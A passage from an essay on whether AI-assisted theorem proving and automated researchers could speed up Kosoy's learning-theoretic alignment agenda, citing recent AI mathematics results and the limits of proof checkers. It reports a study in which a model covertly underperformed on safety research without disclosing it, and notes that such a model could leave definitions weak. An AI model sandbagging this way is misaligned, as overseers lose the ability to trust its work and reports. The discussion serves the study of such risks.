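The closest case to what Kosoy needs is an algorithm with a proved running time for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed how to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife Dana, also a computer scientist, spent roughly two years on it. He quotes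 the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The human researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Within days, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) gave AI-assisted results on finding shortest routes, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Finding a frugal prior differs from the spanning tree problem, which has had an exact definition for about a century. Nobody has a comparable definition of a world that is rich enough to resemble reality and structured enough to plan in. Theorists working on spanning trees also knew that a fast solution was plausible, because a randomised linear-time algorithm existed and the best earlier method without randomness was slower only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist.

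Some recent AI results are closer to the agenda's own mathematics. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports two that OpenAI released on 24 November. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the numbers have. A planner uses linear programming to find the best point of a polytope in compositional polytope MDPs. The other is an algorithm that finds the best strategy in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games with chance but no hidden information. An agent that plans for the worst case plays such a game against nature. Backward planning already solves these games over a fixed number of steps, but it becomes slow when the important rewards are billions of steps away.

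OpenAI had been making quick progress on these games. In early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed only quasipolynomial algorithms for them, which are slower than polynomial ones but much faster than exponential ones. The polynomial algorithm followed about seven weeks later. It still needs a list of the game's states, so it doesn't help with worlds that have too many states to list.

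AI has also changed what theorists consider hard. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving logical formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables. This doesn't overturn the hardness results for planning and learning, which rely only on the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time method exists. Aaronson is still 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. But some infeasible problems may be somewhat easier than theorists thought.

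### Open problems a machine could attack

The agenda already has many problems that an AI could work on, with a proof checker verifying its proofs. For example, an AI could prove or refute Kosoy's conjecture that, with the right balance of patience and noise, players with finite-state strategies in any repeated game reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Noise here means that players sometimes choose a slightly worse strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each gains in any single round by defecting, and it is an equilibrium for both to always defect. This equilibrium breaks down if the players are patient and their choices are noisy. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, loses only the first round against a player who always defects, so such players will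 sometimes try it. Once both do, they earn much more than they would by defecting.

One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* said that people like to talk about automating alignment research, but few think hard about what large numbers of automated researchers should do. The reviewer suggested that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. Another reviewer liked the agenda but thought that approaches that rely on automating research would reduce the risk more. These views are compatible if the automated researchers work on the agenda.

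Even a small group might be able to afford the price. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how the AI safety startup Resolution produced a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, the theorem in geometry on which singular learning theory rests. A researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature, and agents then carried it out in about a week. The proof took about 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $135,000 in model usage, about a third of what Kosoy's group spent in a year. Resolution has already used it to extend parts of singular learning theory. An AI working on superimitation, however, would have far less literature to follow.

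### What a proof checker misses

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions describe the right thing. For example, every theorem about the original bridge transform could have passed a checker, but people could see that the monotonicity principle it led to had absurd consequences.

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right". Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of waiting to see what AI does to it. A poorly chosen definition in alignment could lead to a proof that a dangerous system is safe, whereas in pure mathematics it leads to a dull theory.

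Experiments with automated researchers suggest that being able to check results matters a great deal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. But the methods were judged on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose failures that could be measured this way partly because automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement could let errors pass. Checking whether a definition of "user" or "agent" is right relies on that kind of judgement.

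An AI model working on the agenda might also withhold effort. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A proof checker would reject a faulty proof from such a model but accept a correct theorem about a definition that the model had left weak.

AI can still help with definitions. It could derive the strangest consequences of a proposed definition, and a researcher could then judge whether they are acceptable. For example, an AI might have found the flaw in Kosoy's conjecture about inferring goals from behaviour within an hour. Finding the right replacement takes longer, because someone has to decide how much of a person's goals an AI needs to recover.

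How much time AI saves therefore depends on how much of researchers' time goes to proofs. If proofs take half their time and AI does them instantly, researchers can do about two years of work in thirteen months. If proofs take nine-tenths of their time, they can do about eleven years of work. Eleven years of work by a small group might produce a rigorous toy model of superimitation, but it seems unlikely to produce a system that competes with trained networks. More researchers could work on definitions in parallel, and they would be much more productive now than in 2023.

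Everyone else can use the same AI systems. Any AI company would value an efficient learning algorithm for rich worlds, even without the parts that make it safe, and companies have far more computing power than the agenda's researchers to search for one. AI-assisted theory improves the agenda's chances only if it speeds up alignment work more than it speeds up development of the systems that this work is meant to make safe.
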